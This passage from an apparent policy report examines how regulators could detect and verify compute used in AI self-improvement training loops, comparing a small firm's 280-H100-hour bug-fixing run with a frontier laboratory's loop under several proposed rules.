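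Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check what developers report, including requiring two estimates of the compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size and data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a tenfold difference would suggest that something is wrong. For a model that took 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pre-train, the honest difference could be 16,000 times the compute of the 300-hour run, so comparing totals can't reveal the run. If the developer declares the run, the check can be applied to it separately. At 4.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a model with 32 billion weights can train on about 2.2 billion tokens, so the developer would need to explain a claim of 20 billion. A developer could still pass the check by falsifying both estimates consistently.

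Regulators can also look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. This can work for small runs, because a successful loop produces this pattern, but it also raises false alarms. In one example from Erben and colleagues, nobody had hidden anything, yet a model with 1.3 billion weights improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. Compute also predicts average scores across many tasks much better than scores on a single skill, so an unusual score in one area is only a reason to ask questions.

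Cloud companies' records are much less useful at this scale. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. That is enough to recognise a run on tens of thousands of chips, but a customer renting eight for two days looks like thousands of others. Rules that make cloud companies identify their largest customers would miss such a customer too. Before it was revoked, the US executive order required owners to report clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. European regulators have a further problem because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

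More intrusive monitoring can show regulators what a data centre is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training within a workload that the operator declared as inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so the operator can later prove that its declared work accounts for the traffic. Neither method can settle whether the declared work should be legal, and collecting an agent's runs is ordinary inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking reported compute, or of checking whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

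Whistleblower protection works for runs of any size, because an employee can know about a 300-hour run as easily as a three-month one. The AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection helps most in a company with many employees and a clear duty to report. In a firm of three, everyone who knows about the run may have agreed to it.

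For a run of this size, then, regulators would depend mainly on testing the model, on whistleblowers, and on auditing the developer's records once they have a reason to look.

### A small firm and a frontier laboratory

Suppose a small firm wants an agent that fixes bugs in its software. It takes an open model with 32 billion weights, whose pre-training took 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The model makes 15,000 attempts at old bug reports, averaging 40,000 tokens each, and one in five passes the tests. The firm then trains the model on the 3,000 successes three times. Generating the attempts takes 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and training takes 6.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If the chips reach 5% of top speed during generation and 30% during training, the firm needs about 280 H100-hours.

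A frontier laboratory has pre-trained a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The loop uses another 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for updates. It keeps a tenth of the tokens it generates and trains on them once, so generation takes about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without generation and 1.15 × 10<sup>26</sup> with it.

| Rule | Small firm | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
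| Count generation compute | The loop adds less than 0.002% to the total | The total passes the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold |
| Count fine-tuning above 15% | Far below the cut-off | 10% if only updates count, 43% with generation |
| Threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> for students of other models | Doesn't apply to its own runs, but would if it used another model's | Already over the threshold |
| Notice of changed weights | None, unless the open model is listed | Before each release or internal use |
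| Tests before and after | About 14,000 test runs | A tiny share of the loop's cost |
| Regulate developers spending over $1 billion | Exempt | Regular reports on all its models and systems |
| Restrict other companies' outputs | Can use its own runs | Can use its own runs and its customers' logs |
| Restrict new research | Unaffected, since the method is old | Limits on new methods, and interviews with researchers |

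The 14,000 test runs cover two versions of the model, each with and without a scaffold, on 500 tasks. Each test is repeated seven times, as in JetBrains Research's experiments, to reduce the effect of chance. The firm made 15,000 runs to create its training data, so full testing would almost double the number of runs it pays for. A regulator could reduce the number of test runs by testing small firms' models only for dangerous abilities, or only when a score looks suspicious.

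In the laboratory's case, the two compute estimates would be useful if the regulator applied them to the loop separately. If the laboratory declared only the computation for its updates, the hardware-based estimate would be 4.3 times the declared amount, well beyond the usual error. For the whole model, the same omission would make that estimate only 1.3 times the declared total, which would look normal.

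For the laboratory, the best approach is to regulate the developer, because its duties would not depend on how anyone counted the loop's compute. Tests before and after major updates would let the regulator check the laboratory's reports. Applying the same duties to every small firm would cost far more, and most of these firms are only building better tools for their own work.

The firm is a concern mainly if the open model it starts from is already close to having a dangerous ability. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one. A rule based on that idea could require the original developer to run a few rounds of the loop in a good scaffold and test the result before publishing the weights. One company would then pay for the test before thousands of others could download the model.
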